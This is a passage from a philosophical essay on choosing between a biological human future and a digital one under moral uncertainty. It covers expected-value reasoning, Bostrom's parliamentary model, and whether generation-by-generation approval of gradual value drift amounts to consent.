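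One tiny credence can also reverse the effect of another. Suppose she gives 0.01% credence to a view on which the digital future is a moral horror worth minus a billion. This lowers the digital future's expected value by 100,000, so the human future ranks higher. If she gives the view only 0.0005% credence, the reduction is 5,000, and the digital future ranks higher again. Probably no one could know which of these credences is reasonable.

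Moorhouse and MacAskill use a milder form of this reasoning to decide which possibilities to plan for. If nobody's values would converge on reflection, a future shaped by others would be almost worthless to any one person, so she might try to gain power for herself. But even if she started with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold, the future would contain only a tiny fraction of the value it would have had if she controlled everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, she could do more good by reducing the risk of catastrophe or helping society to flourish. They therefore recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence were possible. The conclusion is attractive, but the comparison assumes that the best future would be worth about as much in both cases. If value depends on her attitudes in one case and not in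 the other, it is unclear what common scale could be used to compare them.

She could avoid choosing a common scale for the stakes by giving every standard the same range, from 0 for the worst future to 1 for the best. The human future would then score 0.99 and the digital one 0.01. But a standard on which the two futures differ only slightly would have as much influence, for the same credence, as one on which they differ enormously.

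In Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates for each standard bargain instead. If delegates are assigned in proportion to her credences, present endorsement gets 99 and the impartial standard gets 1. The lone delegate cannot make humanity digital, but it could trade its vote on everything that happens on Earth for a say over distant galaxies, which the other delegates may care very little about. A standard with a small share of her credence would then have some influence without deciding everything. This works well when there are many decisions to trade. If the only question is whether biological humanity should continue, the lone delegate has nothing to offer and will lose.

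Both methods also assume there is a fact about which standard is right. If Carlsmith is correct that people must at some point choose their values, the woman may be hesitating over a choice, in which case her credences would not be probabilities of anything.

### Approving one step at a time

If we can't tell which standard is right, perhaps we shouldn't try to give a final answer. A reader commenting on MacAskill's essay in Forethought's newsletter asks whether society should always stay open to further change, even after eons. Each generation could, for example, decide only whether to accept the next change. People would then judge something they could largely understand, and no generation would need to approve of the year 3000 in advance. This proposal relies on both the consent of the living and the endorsement of each future's inhabitants, one generation after another.

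The changes can still add up. If each generation keeps 95% of the values it receives and nobody recovers what earlier generations lost, the share that remains after fifty steps is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

More than half is gone after fourteen steps. By the year 3000, after about forty generations, some 13% would remain.

Real values might last better than this. If the same 5% of values keeps changing back and forth with fashion, the other 95% could survive indefinitely. It also matters which values disappear. People could give up most of their opinions about manners and music without much harm, but losing a single value, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, could be a disaster.

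Approval of each step in a series of changes also does not imply approval of the result. Suppose that people approve of societies that keep at least 90% of their values and reject the rest, and that each generation keeps 95% of the values of the one before. The first generation would approve of its children and, narrowly, of its grandchildren, who keep just over 90% of its values, but it would reject its great-grandchildren, who keep less than 86%. Every generation could therefore approve of the next, even though the first would have rejected nearly all of them.

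Approval at every step helps with the permission question, since nobody forces a change on an unwilling generation. It leaves the value question open, because no generation has judged the whole change. The first generation would dislike the result, and the fiftieth would like it partly because the earlier steps shaped what it likes. A realist would ask whether the lost values were worth keeping. Losing 92% of its original values might make a society much better if it began with a Roman slaveholder's values, or much worse if it began with an abolitionist's.

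Even the permission is doubtful if somebody plans the sequence. Suppose a company knows people would reject the digital future, so it proposes fifty small changes, each designed to make the next acceptable. Every generation understands and approves its own step, but the company has hidden the steps' purpose and avoided asking about the digital future itself. To consent properly, people would need to know where the steps would lead, as far as anyone could predict.

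A limit on the total change would prevent this, but it would severely restrict later generations. If every generation had to keep at least half of the original values, change would have to stop after thirteen steps. The fourteenth generation would then have to live by a compromise with people who had been dead for centuries, the kind of rule Jefferson objected to. A better safeguard might be to require extra support only for steps that later generations could not undo.

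Some decisions can't be broken into small, reversible steps, however slowly people approach them. If one generation has fewer children than the last, the next can have more. But a generation that decides there will be no more biological humans, and keeps no means of creating them, rules out every later human future. It would have to judge those futures too, by whatever standard it had, because nobody after it could reverse the decision.
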